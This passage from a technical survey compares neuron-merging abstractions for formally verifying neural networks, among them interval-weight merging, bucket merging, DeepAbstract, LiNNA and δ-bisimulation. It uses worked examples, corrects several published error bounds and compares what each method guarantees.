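The first example uses a leaky ReLU, which halves negative values instead of turning them into zero. At x = 1 the original outputs are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The merged network has only one hidden value and no negative outgoing weights, so its outputs can never have opposite signs. The example for the averaging condition uses a function that passes on values of at least 1 and replaces all others with 0. At x = 1 the original outputs are 1, 1 and 0. The merged neuron can only be 0 or 1, so y₁ can only be 0 or 2.

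Both problems have a remedy. If the activation values have a known lower bound, adding a constant makes them non-negative, and the next layer can subtract the constant's effect. This adds at most one neuron per layer. For tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, adding 1 always works. Leaky ReLU has no lower bound in general, so the shift works only on a bounded input region, and the abstraction is valid only there. For a function with a jump, the abstract neuron can be allowed to take any value within the jump.

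Sotoudeh and Thakur's framework can also replace intervals with more detailed sets of weights. In the network above, the merged weights to y₂ and y₃ come from the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), which both add up to 2. Separate intervals lose this relation. An octagon also limits the sums and differences of pairs of weights, so it preserves the relation and therefore the fact that y₁ = y₂ + y₃.

More detailed sets take more computation to build. The paper's general algorithm lists every way to pick one original neuron from each group. For two adjacent layers of 50 neurons in groups of five, that means 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, combinations. Intervals avoid this because they need only the minimum and maximum of each weight. The paper has no experiments, so the practical value of the more detailed sets is unknown.

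INNAbstract, which Boudardara, Boussif, Meyer and Ghazel published in 2023, also extends the use of interval weights. According to Ladner and Althoff, it covers ReLU and odd, monotone activation functions such as tanh, but they dispute that its output ranges are tight enough to be useful. A function is odd if reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. Meyer gives a rule for merging neurons with odd, increasing activation functions. The incoming weights become intervals, and the outgoing weight is the sum of the absolute values of the original outgoing weights.

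Suppose two tanh neurons have weighted sums z₁ and z₂, and each has one outgoing connection, with weights u and −w, where u and w are positive. Since −w·tanh(z₂) = w·tanh(−z₂), together they contribute u·tanh(z₁) + w·tanh(−z₂). This is u + w times a weighted average of tanh(z₁) and tanh(−z₂), which a single tanh neuron can produce for some weighted sum between z₁ and −z₂. The merged neuron's incoming intervals therefore have to cover the first neuron's weights and the second neuron's weights with their signs reversed. When the pair feeds several neurons, each may need a different average, so the range computation must let the merged neuron take a different value on each connection, as interval arithmetic does.

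### Bucket merging

Ladner and Althoff's method looks at how much each neuron's output can vary on the input region, and deletes neurons that vary little. It reduces the network while a verifier is pushing a set through it, so it can use the set that has reached the current layer. For each hidden layer it does the following:

1. Enclose the set of values entering the layer in a box, with one interval per value.
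2. Push the box through the layer's weights and activation function. This gives output bounds for every neuron in the layer.
3. Sort the neurons into buckets. A bucket has a centre y and a tolerance δ, and it holds neurons whose output bounds lie entirely between y − δ and y + δ.
4. Delete the neurons in the buckets. Multiply their output bounds by their outgoing weights, and add the resulting intervals to the biases of the next layer.
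5. Push the original set, usually a zonotope, through the smaller layer.

Step 2 uses plain intervals over only the next layer, so it takes little compute, and the verifier never has to build a zonotope for the full layer.

The centres can be static or dynamic. Static centres are the values at which an activation function levels off: 0 for ReLU, −1 and 1 for tanh, and 0 and 1 for the sigmoid. Dynamic centres are the midpoints of the neurons' bounds. The method uses a dynamic bucket only if it holds more than one neuron.

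If x lies between −0.1 and 0.3 in the small network, and the bucket has centre 0 and tolerance 0.1, the method keeps the first hidden neuron because its value can reach 0.3, which is outside the bucket. The second neuron's value stays between 0 and 0.1, so the method deletes it and adds 2 × [0, 0.1] = [0, 0.2] to the output's bias. The resulting abstract network is ReLU(x) + [0, 0.2]. Its maximum on this region is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the original network and 1.2 for interval-weight merging. Outside the region, the abstract network can be badly wrong. For example, at x = −1 it returns at most 0.2, while the original returns 2.

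Step 4 uses each neuron's own bounds and ignores the bucket's centre. Neurons in the same bucket therefore don't need to resemble each other for the result to be sound, but each should vary little. Bucket merging is similar to Liu and colleagues' Freeze operation, but it keeps both ends of a neuron's range instead of one.

### The soundness proof

Let B be the deleted neurons in a layer and K the ones that stay, with values h_B and h_K. In the original network, the next layer's weighted sums are

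W_K h_K + W_B h_B + b.

For every input in the region, h_B lies within the output bounds I_B. Replacing h_B with all of I_B can only add possibilities, so

W_K h_K + W_B h_B + b ∈ W_K h_K ⊕ (b ⊕ W_B I_B),

where ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The bracket on the right is the abstract network's interval bias. Applying the same activation function to both sides preserves the containment. In the next layer, the method computes bounds from a set that already contains the original's values, so the same argument applies again, up to the output.

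The interval bias loses precision because it doesn't capture how the deleted neurons vary with the others. In the example, the abstract network allows the second hidden neuron to be 0.1 when x = 0.3, although that neuron is 0 whenever x is positive.

The proof needs only valid bounds and doesn't depend on the sign of any value or the shape of the activation function, so the method works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. Ladner and Althoff prove containment for the whole set of outputs. Elboher and colleagues, in their 2025 proof-production framework, instead state that for every input x in the region, the abstract network's output set contains the original network's output at x.

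### Choosing the tolerance

A larger δ deletes more neurons and widens the biases, but the number deleted is hard to predict. The user or an outer loop therefore sets a target fraction of neurons to keep, and the algorithm finds a matching δ for each layer. It multiplies δ by ten until enough neurons fall into buckets, then refines it by binary search.

The outer loop starts by keeping a very small fraction of the neurons and tries to prove the property. If the proof fails, it raises the fraction and tries again, and at a fraction of 1 it uses the original network. For one difficult handwritten digit, the proof succeeded once 30% of the neurons remained. Unlike the loop in category merging, this one needs no counterexample. But if the back-end is incomplete, as zonotope propagation is, the loop can reach the full network without finding an answer.

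### Deleting neurons without losing precision

If a ReLU neuron is off throughout the input region, its output bounds are both 0. Bucket merging with δ = 0 deletes the neuron and adds [0, 0] to the next bias, which leaves that bias unchanged. On a ReLU digit classifier with six layers of 200 neurons, Ladner and Althoff found that most of the neurons they merged were of this kind, so changing the tolerance made little difference to the network's size. A complete verifier with the same bounds wouldn't need to split on these neurons, so deleting them makes each calculation smaller but doesn't reduce the number of cases it has to check.

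Replacing always-on neurons with intervals would lose precision, because their outputs vary with the input. Zhong, Wang and Khoo's exact merging avoids this. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2, then ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x + 1) equals 3x + 2, which a single neuron can compute. In general, the merge needs at most one new neuron for each neuron in the next layer, with a constant added where necessary to keep the new neuron switched on. This reduces the neuron count when a layer's always-on neurons outnumber the neurons in the next layer.

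### Results on image classifiers

Ladner and Althoff tested their method on 100 correctly classified images per dataset. When each pixel could change by 0.01, the method kept between 5% and 15% of the neurons on average in fully connected MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons. The reduced networks were still precise enough to verify every image.

Convolutional networks also offer a chance to merge neurons, because they apply the same small filter across the whole image. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, so the filter gives them similar values. These values are rarely at the points where an activation function levels off, which makes dynamic buckets important. On a convolutional network with sigmoid activations, dynamic buckets merged a large share of the neurons, while static buckets merged hardly any.

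Ladner and Althoff also ran the automatic search on the Marabou benchmark, a set of three convolutional CIFAR-10 classifiers. The experiment used zonotopes, not the verifier that shares the benchmark's name. On average, about 10% of the neurons remained. They give no verification times for these networks, but on two MNIST networks the time fell roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

The method can also compress the input image by placing a layer that copies the image in front of the network and then reducing that layer. For a convolutional MNIST network, this left an average of 28 of the 784 input values and cut the total time from 4.59 seconds to 0.78 seconds.

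### Where the guarantees hold

For ReLU networks, interval-weight merging depends only on the original weights and biases, so one abstract network works for every input region and property. A bucket-merged network is valid only within the input region used to build it. Neither guarantee depends on the output condition, though bucket merging's automatic search uses that condition to decide how far to reduce the network.

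A reduced network that stays valid on smaller regions is useful when a verifier splits the input region into pieces. Ladner and Althoff reduced an ACAS Xu network once, on the full region, and reused the result on every piece. For the one property they report, 61.33% of the neurons remained, and the average time over ten runs fell from 7.38 seconds to 4.21, including the time to build the reduced network. This is a much smaller reduction than on the image classifiers. Reducing the network again on each piece would give tighter bounds and could delete more neurons, but the verifier would have to spend time on the reduction for every piece.

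They also reused a reduced network in a simulated quadrotor flown by a neural network. Once the quadrotor had nearly settled at its target altitude, they enlarged its set of possible states by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the controller for that larger set. The reduced controller was valid for 60% of the remaining steps. In the others, the quadrotor's possible states extended beyond the enlarged set, so the verifier had to go back to the original controller.

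Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022) tried to combine global and local guarantees in a method called GINNACER. Its bounds hold over the whole input domain and are exact at one chosen input. In their experiments, these bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than those of earlier global methods and competitive with those of local ones.

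## What is guaranteed when neurons are merged because they behave alike on sample data?

Merging neurons because they behave alike on sample data gives error bounds that hold only for the sampled inputs, not for the region around them. A user can find the exact error on those inputs anyway by running both networks. Category merging and the interval methods guarantee more, because their abstract networks cover all of the original's possible outputs, at least within a chosen input region.

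### Keeping one neuron per cluster

Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, merge neurons that give similar outputs on a set of sample inputs, such as training images. Their method works through the hidden layers in order and does the following in each one:

1. Run every sample through the network and record each neuron's outputs. With 1,000 samples, each neuron gets a list of 1,000 numbers, its activation vector.
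2. Sort the neurons into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that looks for k groups of vectors lying close together.
3. Keep the neuron nearest the centre of each cluster as its representative, and delete the others.
4. Give the representative the sum of the outgoing weights of all the neurons in its cluster. Its incoming weights stay the same.

To set the number of clusters, the method searches each layer for the smallest number that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen level.

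For example, the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.8x) has two hidden neurons, which output 0.25 and 0.2 on the single sample x = 0.25. If the method merges them and keeps the second, the abstract network is 2·ReLU(0.8x), which returns 0.4 at the sample instead of 0.45.

Wide networks shrink the most. When Ashok and colleagues let accuracy on MNIST fall by at most 1%, the remaining fraction was 0.94 for a network with six layers of 50 neurons and 0.38 for one with six layers of 1,000. They then ran DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier that encloses each neuron between two linear functions. It timed out after an hour on the larger network but finished within 21 minutes on its abstract version. The proof covers only the abstract network, so it would apply to the network in use if a user deployed the abstract network in place of the original.

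### The bound for sampled inputs

Ashok and colleagues bound the error one layer at a time. Let errᵢ be the difference between the two networks' values in layer i, and let εᵢ hold the distance between each neuron's activation vector and its representative's. For every sampled input,

|errᵢ₊₁| ≤ |Wᵢ errᵢ| + εᵢ₊₁,

where Wᵢ holds the weights from layer i to layer i + 1. Errors from earlier layers pass through the weights, and merging in the new layer adds its own. In the example, ε is 0.05, and so is the error in the output.

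The formula requires signed errors. Suppose two neurons are each off by at most 0.1, and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1. Substituting 0.1 for both errors gives 0, but errors of 0.1 and −0.1 would change the next sum by 0.2. If we know only the sizes of the errors, we have to use the absolute value of each weight.

The bound covers only the samples, which is the bigger limitation. At x = 1, the two neurons in the example differ by 0.2 instead of 0.05, and the networks return 1.8 and 1.6. If the only sample had been x = −1, both neurons would have returned 0 and the bound would have been 0, although the networks differ at every positive input.

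### The bound for perturbed inputs

Robustness concerns the inputs around a sample, so Ashok and colleagues add a theorem for a sampled input shifted by δ. It bounds the total error by

|W̃_L ⋯ W̃₁ δ| + |err_L|,

where the matrices W̃ hold the abstract network's weights and err_L is the output error at the sample.

As printed, this bound can fail because positive and negative weights cancel. Suppose a network passes two inputs unchanged to two ReLU neurons with outgoing weights 1 and −1, and no neurons are merged. On the input (0, −2), both neurons and the network output 0. Shifting the input by (1, 1) gives (1, −1), which activates only the first neuron, so the network's output rises to 1, even though the printed bound is |1 − 1| = 0.

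The theorem may be meant to use absolute values, but the proof in the preprint's appendix doesn't use them either. The proof assumes that the activation function never returns more than its input, which is false for ReLU at negative inputs. Replacing every weight with its absolute value makes the formula valid for ReLU networks, and the formula then gives 2 in this example.

Even the repaired formula doesn't establish robustness. The appendix defines the total error as the abstract network's output at the shifted input minus the original's output at the unshifted one. Robustness depends on the original's output at the shifted input, which this definition omits. For the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.8x), the abstract output at the sample is 0.4, and a shift of 0.75 gives a bound of 1.6 × 0.75 + 0.05 = 1.25. The robustness check that Ashok and colleagues propose would therefore put the output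 at no more than 1.65, but the original returns 1.8 at x = 1. The original's weights give a valid limit of 0.45 + 1.8 × 0.75 = 1.8, but that calculation needs no abstract network.

### Carrying a DeepPoly proof back to the original

Ashok and colleagues consider these bounds too coarse for most purposes, so they also describe a way to lift a proof from the abstract network to the original. They run DeepPoly on the abstract network and then widen its bounds layer by layer to allow for the deleted neurons. For an upper bound, they assume each representative's output could be ε higher where its outgoing weight is positive and ε lower where the weight is negative. For a lower bound, they do the reverse.

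In their example, DeepPoly shows that the right class scores at least 5 on the abstract network and the wrong class at most 4. Lifting changes these bounds to 5 − 2ε and 4 + ε, so the proof carries over only if ε is below 1/3.

They tested this on an MNIST network with six layers of 300 neurons. On the original network, DeepPoly verified 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. After clustering removed 265 of the 1,800 hidden neurons, leaving about 85%, lifting succeeded for 195 images. The whole process took 36 minutes, including only 18 seconds for clustering and lifting.

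Precision then fell sharply. Lifting succeeded for 63 images with 325 neurons removed. With 350 removed, it succeeded for none, although DeepPoly still verified 196 images on the abstract network.

The lifting theorem has two gaps. One is that ε is computed from the samples, but the proof assumes it holds for the whole region. For the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.8x) with x between −0.5 and 1, the representative's output is at most 0.8. With ε = 0.05, the lifted upper bound is 2 × (0.8 + 0.05) = 1.7, but the original network reaches 1.8 at x = 1.

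The other gap appears when merged neurons have outgoing weights of opposite sign. If the example is changed to y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.8x), the outgoing weights 1 and −1 add up to 0. The abstract network therefore always returns 0, and the lifted bounds are also 0 because ε is multiplied by that sum. The original network returns 0.05 at the sample, so the theorem fails there even without a perturbation. Multiplying ε by the sum of the absolute values of the original weights would close this gap.

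The 195 lifted proofs therefore don't establish that the original network is robust on those images. It probably is, since DeepPoly verified at least 192 of them on the original directly. Ladner and Althoff write that 80–90% of neurons remain when clustering on data must have formal error bounds. Lifting worked in the same range, but the lifting results rest on sampled distances, so valid bounds might require keeping even more neurons.

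### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

Chau and colleagues extend this approach in a tool called LiNNA, which replaces a neuron with a linear combination of several neurons instead of with a single similar one. LiNNA keeps a subset of each layer's neurons, called the basis, and looks for coefficients that make a weighted sum of the basis neurons match the deleted neuron on the samples.

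Suppose a deleted neuron has outgoing weights 1 and 2, and LiNNA approximates it as 0.5 times neuron A plus 2 times neuron B. LiNNA then adds half of the deleted neuron's outgoing weights to A's and twice those weights to B's. If A's weights were −1 and 3, they become −0.5 and 4. If B's were −2 and 1, they become 0 and 5.

This can work much better than clustering. In the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.8x), the first neuron's output is always 1.25 times the second's, and LiNNA can find this ratio from the sample x = 0.25. Its abstract network, 2.25·ReLU(0.8x), equals the original for every x. But the sample doesn't prove that the ratio holds for other inputs.

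Chau and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the basis. A greedy search repeatedly deletes the neuron that the others can best replace, and a simpler rule keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most across the samples. On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, the greedy search took 47 seconds on average and the simpler rule about one second, with only slightly lower accuracy. Both used least squares to find the coefficients. When the greedy search instead used linear programming to minimize the sum of absolute errors, its time rose to 5,130 seconds.

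LiNNA can also restore deleted neurons when the abstract network labels an input differently from the original. In one test on MNIST, deleting more neurons than necessary and then restoring some gave higher accuracy than only deleting neurons until the network reached the same size. This refinement corrects the abstract network on particular inputs, so it doesn't extend the guarantee to a region of inputs.

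### How LiNNA's bound grows with depth

For every sampled input, LiNNA's theorem bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs by

b(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a).

Here L is the number of layers, including the input and output layers. The other two quantities are a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε:

- λ limits how steep the activation function is, and equals 1 for ReLU.
- ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any layer's weight matrix.
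- ε is the largest error that any replacement makes on the samples.
- η limits how much the replacements add to the outgoing weights.

The formula comes from a simple recursion in which each layer multiplies the existing error by a and adds b. With a = 3, b = 0.03 and L = 6, the error bound grows from 0.03 to 0.12, 0.39, 1.20 and finally 3.63. Deeper networks with the same a and b fare much worse:

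| Number of layers L | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound | 0.39 | 1.20 | 3.63 | 32.79 | 295.23 |

If a is below 1, the bound never exceeds b/(1 − a), however deep the network is.

The condition on η has the same problem with signs as DeepAbstract's theorem. It adds up the coefficients before taking an absolute value, so coefficients of 100 and −100 cancel. This can break the bound:

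- At the sample, two neurons in the first hidden layer output 1 and 0.99. LiNNA replaces the second with the first, an error of 0.01.
- In the next layer, neurons p and r copy the first of these neurons, and q copies the second. In the original network, r = 1 and 100p − 100q = 1, so the theorem's conditions allow LiNNA to replace r with 100p − 100q.
- The earlier replacement has raised q from 0.99 to 1, so 100p − 100q is now 0. If the network's output is r, it falls from 1 to 0.

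For this network, a = 3, b = 0.02 and L = 4, so the theorem's error bound is only 0.26. Summing the absolute values of the coefficients instead would fix the condition, but a would then be much larger.

Chau and colleagues conclude that errors in practice are far smaller than the worst-case bound. That is plausible given how fast the bound grows, but their experiment didn't compare errors with the bound. Instead, they divided each neuron's error on test images by its largest error on the training data. For some neurons this ratio exceeded 1, so the largest training error isn't a safe limit even for ordinary test images. The geometric mean of the ratio over the images was very small on a network that kept 70% of its neurons, and below 0.3 in all but one case when only 10% remained. However, a geometric mean is a poor guide to the worst case because a few values near zero can pull it down.

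### Comparing weights instead of data

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, merges neurons based on their weights, so the method needs no samples. It borrows bisimulation from the theory of computation, where two systems are bisimilar if they match each other step by step. Two neurons can be merged without error if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group of merged neurons in the previous layer. For example, suppose one neuron receives weights 1 and 3 from a merged pair and another receives 2 and 2. The two neurons in the pair always have equal values and both weight totals are 4, so the neurons receiving them always agree.

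An algorithm finds the smallest network of this kind by starting with large groups and splitting them until all the totals match. But exact matches are rare in trained networks, so Prabhakar also defines δ-bisimulation, which lets biases and totals differ by up to δ. There is then no unique best grouping. For example, with δ = 0.2, a neuron with incoming weight 1.0 could merge with one at 0.8 or one at 1.2, but not with both.

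For an input v, the bound on the output error should be

((2a)^k − 1)·b/(2a − 1),

where k is the number of layers after the input. These are not LiNNA's a and b. For ReLU networks, a is the largest number of neurons in any layer times the largest absolute weight, and b = (pΛ‖v‖ + 1)δ. Here p is the largest number of groups in a layer, ‖v‖ is the largest absolute input value, and Λ limits how fast the network's values can change with its input.

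Prabhakar's paper prints (2/a)^k instead of (2a)^k. Chau and colleagues correct this in a footnote as a probable typo. Their correction is right because the proof's recursion multiplies the error by 2a at each layer. For a = 3 and k = 2, the printed version gives a negative bound, while the corrected one gives 7b.

Another error affects networks with biases. The proof assumes that the network's values never exceed Λ‖v‖, which would make them all zero when the input is zero. Suppose the input is 0 and the first neuron has bias 100 and feeds two neurons with weights 1 and 1.1. All other weights are 1, so the output is 100 + 110 = 210. Merging the two neurons and keeping the weight 1 reduces the output to 200. This is a change of 10, but with δ = 0.1 the corrected bound allows only about 2.5. Adding the size of the network's values at zero input to Λ‖v‖ would fix this step.

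Prabhakar's bound holds for any input v, so using the largest ‖v‖ in a region gives a bound for the whole region. This is an advantage for verification, although Chau and colleagues count it as a drawback that the bound depends on one specific input, whereas theirs covers a set of samples. However, the bound can be very large. With three hidden layers of 100 neurons and a largest weight of 0.5, a is 50 and the bound is about a million times b. Prabhakar reports no experiments, so Chau and colleagues had to write their own implementation of the method to compare it with LiNNA. Their version compares individual weights rather than totals, so it would treat the weights 1 and 3 as different from 2 and 2.

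### Extending a bound to a whole region

One way to extend an error bound from sampled inputs to other inputs is to bound how fast each network's output can change. The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.8x) has a slope of at most 1.8, and the clustered network has a slope of at most 1.6, so the gap between their outputs changes by at most 3.4 per unit of x. The error is 0.05 at x = 0.25, so at x = 1 it is at most 0.05 + 3.4 × 0.75 = 2.6. This bound is valid but far above the true error of 0.2.

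Bounding the neurons themselves over the region, as bucket merging does, is usually better. In the same example, the two neurons differ by at most 0.2 for x between −0.5 and 1. Using 0.2 as ε raises the lifted upper bound from 1.7 to 2, which is above the original network's maximum of 1.8. However, a verifier then has to compute such bounds for the original network's neurons, including those that merging will delete.

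Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, bound the output error directly. They join the original and the small network into one network that feeds the same input to both and subtracts their outputs. Set propagation through this joint network gives a bound ε on the difference for every input in the region. They then enlarge the set of forbidden outputs by ε and verify the small network against the enlarged set. The method works however the small network was made, so it could also turn a DeepAbstract or LiNNA network into a sound abstraction.

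They replaced ACAS Xu networks with networks of two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, a remaining fraction of 0.07, and checked one property on 27 of them. The small networks were enough to prove the property for 18. The other nine were inconclusive, and verifying the originals showed that six were safe and three were not.

The 18 networks were mostly easy to verify. Verifying all 27 originals took 2,238 seconds, of which these 18 took 446. Trying the small networks first and then verifying the nine remaining originals takes about 1,805 seconds, or 19% less. These times appear to leave out the computation of ε, which requires set propagation through a network that contains the whole original. Computing ε is worthwhile mainly if the user wants to check many properties on the same region.

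### Merging for compression

Many researchers merge neurons so that networks use fewer resources, which doesn't require a bound over a region. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (Kuniya and Ohkubo, 2026) clusters neurons by their weights or their activations. One of its methods builds a cluster's representative by averaging the neurons' outputs on the samples, applying the inverse of the sigmoid, and fitting new incoming weights by least squares.

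Kuniya and Ohkubo got their highest accuracy on MNIST by clustering neurons by weights and then fitting the representatives to activations. Fitting them to the network's responses to random inputs also worked well. They judge their methods by test accuracy and compression time and give no error bound.

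## Do these guarantees mean the same thing?

The methods give different kinds of guarantees, as applying each of them to the same small network shows. The network is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.8x), with x between 0 and 1. Both hidden neurons are on throughout this range, so y = 1.8x and the output ranges from 0 to 1.8.

### One network, several abstractions

Category merging treats both neurons as increasing, keeps the larger incoming weight and adds the outgoing weights. The abstract network is 2·ReLU(x), and its output is never below the original's. Because the inputs are never negative, it equals 2x and the first-layer problem doesn't arise.

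Interval-weight merging gives the merged neuron an incoming weight of [0.8, 1] and an outgoing weight of 2. Each input x therefore produces every output from 1.6x to 2x.

Bucket merging uses the neurons' output bounds on the region, which are [0, 1] and [0, 0.8]. With a tolerance of 0.5, a bucket centred on 0.5 holds both neurons. The method deletes them and adds their bounds to the output's bias, so the abstract network returns [0, 1.8] for every x.

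Clustering with x = 0.5 as the only sample records activations of 0.5 and 0.4. If it keeps the first neuron, the abstract network is 2x and the sampled error bound is 0.1, but the error at x = 1 is 0.2.

Clustering and category merging can thus produce the same network with different guarantees, and the network's weights don't show which guarantee applies. Both neurons are equally far from the cluster's centre at 0.45, so either could be the representative. Keeping the second neuron gives 1.6x, which is too low at every positive input.

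With δ = 0.2, Prabhakar's δ-bisimulation allows either 2x or 1.6x as the abstract network. Its error bound covers every input. For this network, the corrected formula gives a bound of 1 + 1.8|x|, which is 2.8 at x = 1, fourteen times the true error of 0.2. At x = 0 the networks agree, but the bound is still 1 because the formula allows for biases that differ by δ.

Zhong, Wang and Khoo's exact merging and LiNNA can both reproduce the original function exactly, using a single neuron that computes 1.8x. But exact merging proves equality on the whole region, while LiNNA's theorem covers only x = 0.5.

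### The ranking depends on the property

The table shows the largest output that each sound abstraction allows on two regions. For δ-bisimulation, this is the largest output of the abstract network 2x plus the error bound.

| Abstraction | Output for input x | Largest on [0, 1] | Largest on [0, 0.1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 1.8x | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Category merging | 2x | 2 | 0.2 |
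| Interval-weight merging | [1.6x, 2x] | 2 | 0.2 |
| Bucket merging, built for [0, 1] | [0, 1.8] | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bucket merging, rebuilt for [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.18] | not valid | 0.18 |
| δ-bisimulation | [0.2x − 1, 3.8x + 1] | 4.8 | 1.38 |

Bucket merging proves that y is at most 1.9 on [0, 1], but category merging doesn't. If we reuse the same abstract networks on [0, 0.1], only category merging proves that y is at most 0.25. For a region from 0 to r, category merging gives a maximum of 2r, while the reused bucket network always gives 1.8. Category merging is therefore tighter when r is below 0.9, and bucket merging is tighter above 0.9.

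Bucket merging keeps the range of each deleted neuron but not how its value depends on x, while category merging keeps that dependence but makes the slope too steep.

Rebuilding the bucket network for [0, 0.1] lowers its maximum to 0.18, which proves the second property. On this network, rebuilding gives the exact output range for any region of non-negative inputs, because both neurons reach their upper bounds at the same input. Bucket merging may not be more precise in general, though, even if we rebuild the bucket network for each region.

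This fails when neurons push the output in opposite directions. Add a third neuron, ReLU(1.5x), with an outgoing weight of −1, so that the original output becomes 0.3x. Then reduce the three neurons to two:

- Category merging combines the two increasing neurons and gives 2x − 1.5x = 0.5x, which is at most 0.5 on [0, 1].
- Bucket merging does best by deleting ReLU(0.8x). This gives x − 1.5x + [0, 0.8], which reaches 0.8 at x = 0.

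Category merging can now prove that the output is at most 0.6, but bucket merging cannot, although both abstract networks have two hidden neurons and the bucket network was made for this exact region. So no single ranking of these methods by precision always holds, even when the region and the size of the abstract network are fixed.

### Enclosing a region or enclosing each input

Enclosure has a weaker and a stronger meaning. Ladner and Althoff aim to build a reduced network such that, if its outputs over the region avoid the unsafe set, the original network's outputs do too. This holds if the reduced network's outputs, taken together, cover all the original outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur use a stronger definition, in which the abstract output set at each input must contain the original output at that input.

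The difference matters when a user reuses the abstract network. For example, 1.8(1 − x) meets the weaker condition as an abstraction of 1.8x on [0, 1], because both functions have outputs from 0 to 1.8. But on [0.9, 1], the abstract output is at most 0.18 while the original is at least 1.62, so a verifier that reused the abstraction there would prove false properties.

Bucket merging avoids this problem. Its construction encloses the output at each input, so the abstract network stays valid on every smaller region.

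*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses bucket merging to find a set of input features whose values guarantee the network's answer even if the other features vary within some radius. Each candidate set defines its own input region, and many of these regions overlap. The existing abstract network stays valid when another feature is fixed, because the region shrinks, but it has to be rebuilt when a feature is released, because the region grows.

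### What each method promises

The next table compares the guarantees after the repairs from earlier sections for negative inputs, cancelling signs and biases. "Check" means the user must run the counterexample through the original network.

| Method | Promise | Where it holds | Tied to an output condition | Outputs and activations | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category merging | Upper bound | All inputs | Yes | One output; ReLU | Check |
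| Interval-weight merging | Two-sided enclosure | All inputs | No | Any number; ReLU, some others after a shift | Real if the whole output set is forbidden, otherwise check |
| Bucket merging | Two-sided enclosure | One region | No | Any number; any element-wise activation | Real if the whole output set is forbidden, otherwise check |
| Exact merging of always-on neurons | Equality | One region | No | Any number; ReLU | Real |
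| Exact bisimulation | Equality | All inputs | No | Any number; any activation | Real |
| δ-bisimulation | Error bound that grows with the input | All inputs | No | Any number; activations of limited slope | Real if the violation exceeds the error bound, otherwise check |
| Clustering | Error bound | Finite sample | No | Any number; ReLU | Check |
| LiNNA | Error bound | Finite sample | No | Any number; activations of limited slope | Check |

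Some of these entries are less restrictive than they look. A category-merged network can be reused when the threshold and the input region change, so Chau and colleagues go too far when they object that it is of no use beyond the property it was built to verify. The example used one network, 2x, for two different properties. For a digit classifier, the output condition depends only on which digit is correct, so ten abstract networks could in principle be enough for every image.

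Elboher and colleagues combine the outputs into one before they classify the neurons, which keeps category merging from growing exponentially with the number of outputs. Ashok and colleagues write that it does grow exponentially. That would be true if the method tracked whether each neuron raises or lowers every output, since ten outputs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

The restriction to ReLU is also partly due to the papers' scope. The proof for category merging needs an activation function that never decreases and never returns a negative value. The sigmoid meets both conditions, so the same merge rule would work for it.

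### When a counterexample is real

Counterexamples from an abstract network are easy to check on the original but may be spurious, although Ashok and colleagues call their transfer trivial. For example, the abstract network 2x violates the property "at most 1.9 on [0, 1]" at every x above 0.95, but the original network violates it at none of these points.

A verifier with a two-sided enclosure can sometimes prove a violation without running the original. For example, the property that y is at most 1.5 on [0, 1] is false. At x = 1, interval-weight merging gives the set [1.6, 2], which is entirely above 1.5, so the original must violate the property there. The same argument proves a violation at every x in [0, 1] above 0.9375. An upper bound of 2x alone can't prove any of these violations, because the original could be anywhere below it.

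The bucket network for [0, 1] also bounds the output from both sides, but its lower bound is 0 for every input, so it can't confirm this violation. Its counterexamples also do little to help locate real ones. Suppose the property is "at most 1.7", which the original network violates only when x is above about 0.944. Category merging allows counterexamples only when x is above 0.85, and the original violates the property on about 37% of that range. The bucket network allows them for any x between 0 and 1, and the original violates the property on less than 6% of that range. A verifier might return x = 0.3, where the original output is only 0.54.

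### Converting one guarantee into another

Some guarantees imply others. Equality is an enclosure of zero width, a two-sided enclosure includes an upper bound, and a guarantee for all inputs applies to any input region. Getting from the weaker guarantee to the stronger one takes extra work.

Running category merging a second time, on −y, adds a lower bound to the upper bound. The two neurons are now decreasing, so the method keeps the smaller weight and returns −2·ReLU(0.8x), which means y is at least 1.6x. Together the two networks give [1.6x, 2x], the same enclosure as interval-weight merging. With it we can prove, for instance, that y is at least 1.2 on [0.8, 1], which we cannot prove from the upper bound alone. The two-sided enclosure requires two abstract networks for each output.

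We can extend a region-specific guarantee to a larger region by dividing that region into pieces and building an abstract network for each. With ten equal pieces of [0, 1], bucket merging encloses the example's output to within 0.18 at every input. But with ten pieces per input, we would need 100,000 networks for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 10⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

No finite number of bounded pieces covers all real inputs, but bucket merging can give a guarantee for all of them if the activation function is bounded. A sigmoid neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so replacing it with [0, 1] is valid for every input, though usually very imprecise. No bounded interval is valid for every input if the neuron is a ReLU whose output can grow without limit.

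Guarantees can also be chained. In their 2025 proof-production framework, Elboher and colleagues prove that "unsatisfiable" carries over from a more abstract network to a less abstract one, so a proof for a network that has been merged several times also holds for the original. In principle a chain can mix methods, but the result has the limitations of each. For example, applying bucket merging to the category-merged network 2x on [0, 1] gives [0, 2] for every x. Only the upper bound, 2, is valid for the original network, and only for inputs in [0, 1]. This result proves neither of the two properties, although each method alone could prove one of them.

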